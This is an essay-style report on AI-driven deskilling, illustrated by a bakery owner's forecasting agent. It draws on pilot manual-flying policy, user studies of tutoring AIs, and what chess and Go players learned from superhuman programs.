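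Regulators protect manual flying with a few firm rules and a lot of advice. To fly a type of aircraft in service, a US airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has also encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) treats manual flight as the foundation for other technical flying skills. In it, the FAA asks airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand when conditions permit, and leaves the decision on each flight to the captain. The FAA also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

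European regulators are more cautious. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which is also non-binding, advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise manual flying on commercial flights. It finds that European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

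The evidence that this advice works is weak. According to PBS, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA hadn't checked whether airlines followed its advice or whether pilots were flying by hand more. Two of the nine airlines the auditors visited actively discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, 50skyshades reports. In a 2019 survey by the airlines' trade association, described in AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*, only 36% of respondents said their airline supported manual flying without restrictions. At three large airlines, manual flying averaged under five minutes per flight, according to ICAO's regional safety advisory *Manual Flight Operations*.

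Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that one reason pilots rarely practise flying by hand is that airlines monitor flight data for deviations, and pilots don't want to trigger an alert. Employees could also avoid practising with an agent if their employer sees every mistake it records.

To find out whether the advice worked, regulators would need to test pilots' unaided skills repeatedly and compare airlines that encourage practice with airlines that don't. Accident rates can't show this. ICAO's advisory credits new cockpit technology with reducing fatal accidents, so flying could become safer overall even while pilots' manual skills declined. US nuclear regulators come closer to the testing that's needed. Gan and Gan report that a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter, and complete 40 supervised hours if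 she falls short. She must also pass an operating test every year. The test is the part most worth copying in a personal agent, because hours of practice don't show what a person can do.

### The person, the employer or the profession?

The owner knows better than anyone else what her time is worth and how much she values the skill for its own sake, which are two of the numbers in the rule. That is a strong reason to let her choose. Belshaw draws a similar view from Harry Braverman, whose 1970s book made "deskilling" a subject of debate. On Belshaw's reading, Braverman objected less to workers losing skills than to managers deciding which skills they lose.

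She is a worse judge of how often the agent is wrong, so the agent should show her its error record on each part of the forecast before she decides what to stop practising.

People also don't always choose freely. Schooling cites a 2026 survey of 2,500 workers and IT leaders for GoTo, a software company, in which 39% of employees said that relying on AI was eroding their skills, and six in ten felt pressure to use it. *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman, 2025) uses the term "capacity-hostile environments" for settings where AI makes it harder for people to develop their abilities. If an employee's targets are based on AI writing the first draft, she can't really choose to write it herself.

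*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* argues that people should keep the skills that personal or collective autonomy depends on, however much they could save by using AI instead. These skills are making informed decisions throughout life, taking part in democratic decisions, and the moral and value-based judgement that the paper says AI can't simulate. The abstract gives four arguments: dependence on AI can be unhealthy, an electromagnetic pulse could disable the machines, autonomy is valuable to humans, and people have a right to an open future. Philosophers of education use this last idea to argue against closing off choices a child may later want.

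The pulse is an extreme version of the fallback argument. The open-future argument matters most for beginners, and gives teachers a reason to choose for pupils who can't yet know what they will need. It is weaker for an adult who has run a business for ten years. The approach also does little to rank ordinary skills. Deciding whether to borrow money for a second shop is clearly an informed decision about the owner's life. Filling in a forecast isn't, but she can't decide well about the loan without understanding what the forecast shows.

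Employers know more than a single worker about where the AI fails, but they don't gain from every skill a worker keeps. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites the economist Gary Becker's argument that a competitive firm won't pay for fully portable training, because a trained worker can take the skill to another employer. In the paper's own model, a firm whose workers can't leave gives its least skilled workers the most involvement, because they improve most as a fallback for the AI. If workers can leave, the firm may instead favour those whose skill is already close to the AI's, because they care most about having jobs that build their skills. In either case, a worker could miss out on practice for reasons unrelated to her own needs.

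Employers are at least worried about deskilling. The same paper cites a 2026 BCG survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw it, and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. Shell already requires employees early in their careers to frame a problem before they use AI, and other institutions require people to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access. The survey measures concern, though, and a concerned firm may still not give employees time to practise.

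A profession can learn from failures too rare for one person or firm to see. It can also protect people who have no say in the choice, such as passengers and patients. That protection matters because, in Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation that bears less than about 3% to 6% of the harm from missed errors, depending on how long failures last, invests nothing in its staff's checking skill. But professions have interests of their own. According to Flying's *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills*, the largest US pilots' union wants its members to fly by hand regularly and opposes airliners with a single pilot. Both positions may be right, but the union also has an interest in airlines needing more pilots.

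Who chooses a skill should depend mostly on who would be hurt by a mistake. A wrong cash-flow forecast mainly hurts the bakery owner, so she should decide whether to learn forecasting, using the agent's error record and its estimate of the practice time. Where mistakes hurt patients or passengers, the profession or its regulator should set a minimum level of unassisted skill and test for it. An employer that wants more than the minimum should pay for the practice time, because the hours come out of the employee's working day and the firm keeps part of the benefit.

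## How much effort will people accept from an agent that teaches?

The bakery owner can learn from a skill-building agent only if she keeps it and answers its questions, and she could easily switch to a rival that just makes the forecast. In experiments, people take more help when they have to give up less to get it, but many take none. They seldom rate a tool lower for making them think if it also helps them finish the job. But they are poor judges of how much they are learning, so they may prefer a tool that teaches them less. Almost all of this evidence comes from students and paid volunteers in short sessions. Nobody seems to have tested whether people stay with an agent that asks them to try the task themselves when a rival simply gives the answer.

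### When help costs a cent more

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* tests whether a small cost changes how much help people take. Its 124 participants, all US adults with degrees, solved puzzles in which they put six objects in order by following five rules. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could click a button for help, then alone again. Each click showed the correct position of one object, chosen at random. Each solved puzzle earned a point worth money, and each click cost a fraction of a point. The researchers randomly assigned participants to pay about 1.5 cents a click, pay about 2.7 cents a click, or have no help.

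| | No help | Help at 2.7 cents | Help at 1.5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average clicks for help | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Gain from first to last phase (correct objects a minute) | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Time per puzzle in the last phase, without help | 92 seconds | 87 seconds | 112 seconds |

People with the cheaper help asked for it twice as often, but the evidence for a real difference is weak (p < 0.10, on a lenient one-sided test). Every group improved with practice, though the group with cheaper help seems to have improved least. In the last phase, that group was as accurate as the others but took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than people who had never had help, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

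People who asked for help did worse afterwards than those who didn't, but the second group includes everyone who had no help button, so the comparison is hard to interpret. Once the researchers allowed for starting ability, the number of clicks didn't predict improvement, but the time people spent on a puzzle before clicking did slightly. Someone who worked alone for one more minute of the 20 could expect to be about 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster afterwards. If that holds for forecasts, the bakery owner could ask for help as often as she likes, provided she tries first.

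In the same paper, 33 of the 82 people with a button (40%) never pressed it, even though it gave correct information for a cent or two. They may not have been trying to do the work themselves, since each click cost money and nobody had told them that the help was always right.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, and a quarter of the time it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing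 functions", and the table groups them because they didn't differ significantly.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
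| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing designs helped people resist bad advice, and people did as well overall as with instant suggestions. But when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

People found the designs that forced them to think more complex than instant suggestions, but didn't find the task any harder. They were slightly less keen to use these designs often, though that difference could be due to chance, and they were clearly least keen on having no AI. So the experiment doesn't show that people reject a tool for making them think. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so their approval is a bad guide to whether a tool is good for them.

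The 199 people in the analysis did a 15-minute online task that they had no reason to care about afterwards. People may tolerate a 30-second wait for a suggestion about a stranger's dinner but not for their own cash-flow forecast.

### Learning more while feeling that one learns less

Soderstrom and Bjork's review described learners who mistake ease for learning. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) found the same mistake among university physics students, who learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt that they had learned less. If the bakery owner makes this mistake, she'll feel that the agent's questions teach her less than a clear explanation would, even though they teach her more.

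Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, found a similar gap with chatbots. They randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates in Europe to one of four chatbots. One simply answered in full, one asked people to explain each answer back in their own words, one offered counterarguments and quizzes, and one gave hints and held back the solution until people had tried. Participants used their chatbot to understand an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about coins and a balance scale, and a researcher marked what they wrote about each.

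On the concept, people with the plain chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored an average of only 1.90 out of 3. People who had to explain answers back rated their understanding lower (4.32) and scored higher (2.36), although the difference in scores could be due to chance. On the puzzle, the plain chatbot group averaged 1.40 out of 4. The group with hints scored about 45% higher, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

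The four groups' ratings of workload, trust and general experience didn't differ significantly, although the hint group had to write more messages. With about 20 people in each group, the study would have missed a modest dislike of any version. The plain chatbot also gave longer answers and lacked the quizzes and summaries the other versions had, so the hints may not explain the whole difference in marks. People also skipped effort when they could. Those in the counterargument group saw about 2.5 quizzes per task and answered 0.8 of them, even though a researcher was watching their screens.

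A personal agent has to show its user that she's improving, because it can't rely on her to notice. For example, it could put her first three predictions of when the cafés would pay next to her latest three, along with the dates the money arrived.

### Do people use learning modes, and do they stay?

The large AI companies have offered learning modes since 2025, but there seem to be no public figures on how many people use them or how many stop. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (October 2025) noted that nobody had systematically evaluated these modes in live classrooms. Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* reported that, in August 2026, OpenAI's head of youth and families said randomized trials of study mode had shown gains, but declined to give numbers.

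OpenAI apparently doesn't expect many teenagers to choose ChatGPT's study mode unprompted, or to put up with it all the time. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) says that OpenAI's own team agrees the standard ChatGPT tends to work as an answer machine. Yet the new version for teenagers doesn't start in study mode. It suggests learning-focused questions and tries to redirect teenagers to study mode when they seem to be skipping their homework.

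Universities have published better records from their own tutors. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations from five tools. Students mostly used the optional tutors when exams were near, and nearly 60% of one tutor's use that semester came in a single exam week. Messages also got shorter around assessments, which the researchers take as a sign that students had stopped exploring and wanted answers.

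Two of those tutors taught the same biochemistry students. The first asked guiding questions but gave answers when a student pressed for them. The second only asked questions until the student showed understanding. The researchers scored how much students resisted guidance from 0 to 1, counting a demand for the answer as 1 and an ignored hint as 0.5. Resistance was 0.16 with the flexible tutor and 0.33 with the strict one. Students used the strict tutor later in the semester, when they were more tired and had exams coming, so its strictness may explain only part of the increase.

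People also tend to use the mode the software suggests. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes an assistant with general, homework and practice modes. It detects homework questions and prompts students to switch to homework mode, which accounted for 54% of conversations. Practice mode, which students had to pick for themselves, was less popular.

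Whether students want only answers depends on who they are and what they need. In Liu's fraction experiment, where nothing depended on whether participants learned, 61% of those with AI said they had mostly asked for answers. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports on students who were given ChatGPT accounts. Their logs show that 56% used it to explain concepts and 29% to draft their answers. Only 17% admitted to drafting when asked, so surveys probably understate this kind of use.

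In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether people leave a tutor that teaches. They gave 132 beginner programmers one of four AI assistants for three short tasks. None would write the full solution. Two gave brief explanations and two only asked questions. One of each kind could also see the problem and the student's code.

| Assistant | "Helped me complete the tasks" (1–5) | Messages per problem | Students who could fully explain a bug afterwards |
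|---|---|---|---|
| Explains, sees the code | 4.27 | 4.1 | 67% |
| Explains, doesn't see the code | 4.16 | 4.7 | 61% |
| Only asks, sees the code | 3.53 | 5.1 | 48% |
| Only asks, doesn't see the code | 4.12 | 11.1 | 50% |

The assistant that saw the students' code and only asked questions got clearly the lowest ratings for getting the tasks done. Of the students who had it, 23% turned to another chatbot, compared with 9–15% in the other groups. That difference could be due to chance, as could the differences in explaining the bug. Of the 20 students who went elsewhere, 17 complained of inadequate guidance. One said the assistant kept answering questions with more questions.

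Students disliked the questions more when the assistant had more information, perhaps because a question is more annoying when the assistant clearly has the answer. The bakery owner's agent always has her bank records and invoices, so its questions may annoy her for the same reason.

In this study, about 15% of students went elsewhere within a week, even though the researchers had told them to use the assistant and they were earning course credit. The real figure may be higher, since students reported it themselves. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a similar split in a class of about fifteen, whose teacher built a tutor that asked questions. He found it excellent for students willing to work with it and useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away". One teacher's impression of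 so few students is weak evidence, but any user of a personal agent can switch to an unrestricted model just as easily.

### Who has a reason to sell an agent that teaches?

A skill-building agent takes eight extra hours of the bakery owner's time a year, which costs her £200 at £25 an hour. That is slightly more than a year of ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month according to Engadget's *OpenAI's $20 ChatGPT Plus is now free for college students*. Counting her time, an agent that teaches would therefore cost her roughly twice as much as a rival with the same subscription price. She spends the extra hours now, but most of the benefit comes later, when she catches mistakes she would otherwise have missed. If she chooses the rival and never learns to catch them, she won't know what she lost.

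Customer satisfaction won't correct this. Kobler and colleagues applied their measures to 100 conversations in which students had rated ChatGPT's replies, and found no link between the students' satisfaction and whether they were exploring or extracting answers (r = −0.02). A company may, without intending to, earn more from customers who can't cope without its agent, because they are less likely to cancel.

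Companies' incentives change when the person who pays isn't the person who makes the effort. A university pays for its students to learn, so a tool that does their assignments is of little use to it. Engadget contrasted OpenAI, which gave students its most powerful tools free before their exams, with Anthropic, which offered universities its learning mode, and suggested that Anthropic's approach might appeal more to institutions. OpenAI has since announced tools that will let schools and countries measure what students learn with AI. Once buyers can compare these results, companies have a reason to compete on them.

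Employers have a weaker incentive to build workers' skills, because a trained worker can leave for another firm. In safety-critical work, a regulator can strengthen that incentive by requiring every firm to show that its staff can work unaided, as nuclear regulators do with reactor operators. No firm then loses customers to a competitor that skips the practice.

None of this helps the bakery owner much, because she is both the buyer and the one who does the work. Nobody else will pay for her to learn, so a teaching agent has to be something she wants.

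### Is it paternalistic to make her try first?

Paternalism is overriding a person's wishes for her own good. The owner is an adult who asked for a forecast, and the agent could show it to her immediately. If the agent makes her guess a payment date first, its developer has put their own view of what is good for her above her request.

Developers can reply that people misjudge what they learn, so her request may rest on a mistake. If she thinks the questions teach her nothing and she's wrong, the developer can show her the test results. But she may accept that the questions teach her something and still prefer to spend the time with her children, in which case she isn't mistaken. Four design changes answer the charge better, with varying success.

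If she decides in January that the agent should ask her about the cafés every month, it is following her own instruction when it asks in June. ChatGPT's Study Hours already work this way for teenagers who set their own hours, although it's ordinary paternalism towards a child when parents set them. But she may know more in June than she did in January. She may have become good at predicting the cafés, or have a sick child at home, and a rule that always enforced her January choice would treat every change of mind as weakness. Letting the commitment lapse after three months unless she renews it after seeing her results would avoid most of this problem. It is not known how many people would make such a commitment or keep it.

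If a user can tell the agent "just do it" at any time, nobody is forcing her to learn, but she might say it every time. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports on 885 programming students who had a "See Solution" button beside a tutor that gave only hints. Their teachers told them they were welcome to use it. Over three tasks, half never used the button, 18% used it once, 18% twice, and 14% all three times. So people don't always use an easy override, at least at first.

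Students who used the override button on every task averaged 66% in supervised exams, compared with 73% for those who never used it. Students in the bottom quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to use it every time. The people with the most to learn may therefore use an override most, though they may also have needed it most, and some students pressed the button out of curiosity. The figures cover one weekly lab, and the share who went for answers may be higher because students could have used another chatbot unseen. Nobody knows how the owner would behave after a year of monthly forecasts.

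The logic puzzle results suggest that she might use the override less if it took even slightly more effort. For example, the agent could ask her to type a word or two about why she's skipping. But if the developer adds this step to steer her, some of the paternalism comes back, so she should be the one to turn it on.

**A limit on practice time** of ten minutes a week comes to 8 hours and 40 minutes a year, which is close to what the skill-building agent uses. With a limit, she knows how much time she is agreeing to, and the agent has to save its questions for what matters most. But filling in the whole table takes three hours, or 18 weeks' allowance, so a yearly allowance that she can save for the two big sessions would suit her better. No limit helps someone who wants no teaching at all.

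**Teaching only when nothing is urgent.** Time pressure was one of the main reasons Kapoor's students gave for asking for the solution, so it makes sense not to quiz the owner an hour before she meets the bank. But having more time may not make people much more willing. About half of the students used the button, whether they started on the last day or two or three days earlier. Only those who started on the first day used it noticeably less (35%), and that difference could be chance. A small business also has something urgent most weeks, so an agent that waits for a quiet one may never teach. It could put a question off twice, then ask her whether she still wants it.

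Letting the user choose in advance whether to be taught best answers the charge of paternalism, because the teaching is then something she asked for. Being able to override that choice protects her if she chose badly. Without her initial agreement, a time limit and good timing make the teaching less annoying, but it is still just as paternalistic.

### Design choices that might win acceptance

Some choices look likely to help, although nobody has tested them on a personal agent that people use for months.

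- **Ask only where her answer adds something.** The assistant that students in Eastwood's study liked least could see their work and still only asked questions. The owner's agent shouldn't ask what the rent is. It can ask when a café will pay, because she may know that its owner is on holiday.
- **Give something back for each answer.** Eastwood's students preferred assistants that explained briefly, and seemed to understand no less. Hou's adaptive tutor, which did much of the work itself, frustrated people less than one that mainly asked questions. Neither study tested people after a delay, so a tutor that explains less might still do better in the long run.
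- **Give way when she insists.** The flexible biochemistry tutor gave answers under pressure but kept adding questions, and it met half the resistance of the strict one. Its conversations were also shorter, at 9 messages instead of 14.5, so students may have put up with it partly because it asked less of them.
- **Start from what she knows.** When testers tried three companies' learning modes for *TeachLM* (2025), the modes spent almost no time finding out what the learner already knew or wanted. A personal agent has months of the owner's forecasts and needn't begin with a beginner's question.
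- **Offer teaching when she sets up the agent.** Few people seem to go looking for a practice mode in a menu. Offering it at the start, with the hours it will take, catches more people and still leaves the choice with them. The evidence comes from three university courses, where other features of the modes differed too.
- **Show her the results.** Since people feel that they learn less when they work harder, the agent should report what she can now do alone. At the launch of study mode, OpenAI said it was exploring goal setting and progress tracking across conversations. There is good evidence that people misjudge their learning, but none that showing them their progress makes them keep an agent.

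Most of the people in these studies were students, who are expected to learn and must take an exam without the AI. The owner has no exam, but she has her own money at stake, so it isn't clear whether she would be more or less patient than they were.

A direct test would give each person one of two agents that produce equally good forecasts at the same price, then count how many people still use each after six months. One agent would simply answer, and the other would first ask users to attempt the forecast themselves. If 60% kept the agent that simply answers and 50% kept the one that asks, the trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

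## Can building skills narrow the gap between people and AI?

If the bakery owner accepts the teaching and keeps her agent for years, she will get better at forecasting, but the agent will probably improve faster because its developer can replace the model behind it several times a year. Chess and Go players learned from programs stronger than they were, and the programs still pulled further ahead. Teaching is therefore unlikely to close the performance gap, except on tasks where a person can get close to the best possible result. It is more likely to help people notice an AI's mistakes and manage without it.

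### Output, judgment and dependence

The output gap is the difference between how well the AI does a task and how well the person does it alone. The judgment gap is about whether she can tell good AI work from bad, and the agent's developer could measure it by the share of the agent's mistakes she misses. The dependence gap is how much worse off she would be if she lost the agent.

It makes more sense to measure the dependence gap as the difference between what an owner can do without her agent and what she could have done if she had never used one, because that difference is a loss the agent caused. The gap could also be measured as the drop from the agent's standard of work to her own when it goes offline. But that drop is as large as the output gap and grows with every upgrade, even if her skill stays the same, and an agent doesn't harm her just by being good.

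The table uses invented figures for her predictions of when the cafés will pay. The assumption is that she would have learned to get 60% of these predictions right without an agent.

| | Before teaching | After a year of teaching | After the agent's next upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's predictions that are right | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Her own predictions that are right | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| Output gap | 25 points | 10 points | 20 points |
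| Agent's mistakes that she misses | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Her skill compared with never having had an agent | 5 points worse | 10 points better | 10 points better |

The upgrade undoes two thirds of her progress on output. She also misses a larger share of the agent's mistakes, assuming the upgrade removes the obvious ones first. But fewer wrong predictions get past her, because the upgraded agent makes fewer. The wrong predictions she misses were 16% of all predictions before the teaching, 10% after it and 7% after the upgrade. The upgrade doesn't change her position without the agent, so a developer can't undo that part of the teaching by improving the agent.

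### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The most direct attempt to teach people something that only a machine knew comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in it that grandmasters lacked. Nobody had written these ideas down, so the researchers had to find them in the activity of the program's neural network:

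1. From a given position, AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations. The researchers took one that it favoured and others that it rated lower.
2. They searched for a pattern in the network's activity that was at least as strong at every step of the favoured line as in the weaker ones. In symbols, they wanted the smallest list of numbers v for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity on the favoured and weaker lines. Keeping v small makes most of its entries zero, so the pattern involves few features.
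3. They kept a pattern only if another AI system learned to play similar positions faster after studying examples of it.
4. They also dropped patterns that they could reconstruct as accurately from human games as from AlphaZero's. This removed 27% of those that remained.

The researchers called each surviving pattern a "concept" and illustrated it with chess puzzles. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Without being told what the concepts were, they then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

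| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put his bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. That weakness makes a later queen sacrifice work, and without it White would be losing. The grandmaster initially solved none of four puzzles for this concept, and later solved two of four.

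The results are promising, but the published study describes no control group. Without a group of grandmasters who tried both sets of puzzles but skipped the lesson, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the concepts. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, AlphaZero's strange solutions may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves. The researchers also counted a solution as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

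The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but if the 13 concepts are the sample, those counts imply at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

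The researchers chose world champions because they suspected that only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn these ideas from examples alone. Other people might need a different kind of lesson. Likewise, an agent that predicts payments from hundreds of patterns in the bank records may have little to teach the owner until it finds a pattern close to something she already knows.

### Go players and programs that show their reasoning

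Go gives better evidence that ordinary professionals can learn from a superhuman program, because thousands of their games are on record. In March 2016 AlphaGo, another Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, studied 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020. For each move they calculated

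human–AI gap = chance of winning after the program's best move − chance of winning after the player's move

with both chances estimated by Leela Zero, a free program of superhuman strength. If Leela Zero gives its own move a 55% chance of winning and the player's move 52%, the gap is 3 points. The average over all moves was about 3.5 points.

For a year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, players could see which moves it had made but not why, and their own moves hardly improved. After Leela Zero came out in October 2017, players could explore any position, see how the program would answer each alternative and watch its estimate of the winning chances change. The gap then narrowed clearly in the first 50 moves of a game but stayed about the same between moves 51 and 140.

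Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn much more from an AI's reasoning than from its actions alone. They support this by comparing players who had access to the programs with players doing military service, who had no access and showed no improvement.

This is good evidence that the programs helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of seeing their reasoning. Leela Zero also gave players an opponent at any hour and answers to questions about their own games. Soldiers probably had less time for Go of any kind. The researchers also judged moves with a program that many of the players may have trained with, so some of the gain could come from memorising its openings. Memorising works best in the opening, because early positions recur from game to game.

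The improvement also seems to have levelled off. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a separate study of Go by Choi and colleagues, in which move quality rose by about two percentage points and plateaued in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) studies professional games from 1980 to 2026. It measures "tension", which is how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. When tension is high, a move in one corner can change a fight elsewhere. Since AlphaGo, professionals have maintained more tension than earlier players did, close to the level of strong programs.

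The rise began around 2008, well before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo can't have caused all of it. More tension also doesn't mean better play, since random moves produce more of it than any expert does for most of the game. In evenly balanced games, human errors increase steadily into the late middle of the game, while the programs' errors seem to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues interpret this to mean that people have learned to enter more complex positions but not to handle them as well as the programs do.

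### A strategy that outlived the machines

The players in these studies could keep consulting their programs between games. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,155 people that tested whether people retain what they learned from a machine once it is gone. Each player made ten moves through a network whose links were worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the 400-point links. Most people avoid early losses and never find those links.

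The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs. The programs had practised on 1,000 networks in the five minutes that people needed to practise on six. From the second generation on, every player was human and used scores to choose a player from the previous generation to learn from. Players knew that some of these candidates might be machines, but not which ones.

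Of the 600 people in all-human groups, one discovered the best strategy and four others learned it from that player. People learned it in all 15 groups that started with machines, and in nine of those groups at least one person in every later generation still used it. The strategy died out in the other six. Between 30% and 50% of the people in groups that had started with machines mentioned accepting losses when they described their approach in writing, which suggests that many of them understood the strategy.

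This is the best evidence that teaching can close the dependence gap, because the skill survived in most groups after the machines were gone. But it is a favourable case, because the whole strategy fits into one sentence and people could see from the scores that it worked. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that people will keep a machine's discovery only if it is hard for them to find, possible for them to learn and visibly better than what they already do. Their counterexample is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Biologists use its predictions but haven't gained a new intuition for how proteins fold, so they depend on it.

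A personal agent could choose what to teach with this in mind. Suppose it predicts 90% of the cafés' payment dates correctly by weighing hundreds of details, while the rule "add two weeks to whatever date a café promises" gets 80% right. The rule is the better lesson because the owner can still use it when the agent is offline.

### How far ahead the engines stayed

Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million tournament moves from 1985 to 2021, including those of each year's top 20 players, with the recommendations of Stockfish, the strongest chess program. The best players' accuracy began to rise in the mid to late 1990s, as powerful home computers and the internet arrived, and levelled off in the early 2010s. The newer neural-network programs had made no clear difference by 2021, though strong ones had been freely available for only about three years.

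Chess computers had already helped ordinary players. Gaessler and Piezunka found these gains by comparing West Germans, who could buy chess computers in the 1980s, with Soviet players, who mostly couldn't.

Chess also allows a comparison of people and programs on one scale. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results, according to

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(difference / 400))

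where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Bilalić and colleagues put Stockfish above 3,550 and Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, at 2,851. With a difference of 700 points, Carlsen would expect fewer than two points from 100 games. The article gives Stockfish a 99.9% chance of winning, but the formula gives an expected score of about 98%. Either way, it would be a rout.

| | Earlier rating | Later rating | Gain per year |
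|---|---|---|---|
| Best human player | 2,720 (Garry Kasparov, 1985) | 2,872 (Carlsen, 2013) | About 5 points |
| Best program that players could get | 2,712 (2002) | Over 3,550 (about 2023) | About 40 points |

People and programs are rated on separate lists, so the comparison is rough. But even if people's entire gain came from learning from computers, that learning slowed the growth of the output gap only from about 40 points a year to about 35.

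The gap in Go is even wider. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no person has been rated above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Researchers had to work out that rating from games between programs, because people lose every game. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that the version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by three games to none in 2017 lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11 a few months later. By the Elo formula, that is a difference of more than 350 points, so the best Go program's rating rose more in a few months than the top human chess rating did in three decades.

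For a while people hoped that teams of humans and machines would beat either one alone. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov describes a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mix of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had strong programs. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machines mattered more than the strength of the player or the computer.

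That tournament took place when people and programs were about equally strong, since the best available program passed a rating of 2,870 only in 2006. Today a player can improve on Stockfish only by spotting the rare positions where it is wrong. Correspondence chess shows how rarely this is enough to win. Its players have days for each move and may consult programs, and nearly all games in its top events now end in draws.

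Research outside chess supports the same conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that combining people with AI tended to improve results where the people were better than the AI alone, and to worsen them where the AI was better.

### Why the two rates can't be subtracted

Good tutoring raises a median learner's performance by about 0.7 standard deviations, to about the 76th percentile. She gets this gain once for each skill, and nothing in the tutoring research suggests that she could repeat it every year.

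AI seems to be improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half of the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimated this at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated that the length of task completed 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

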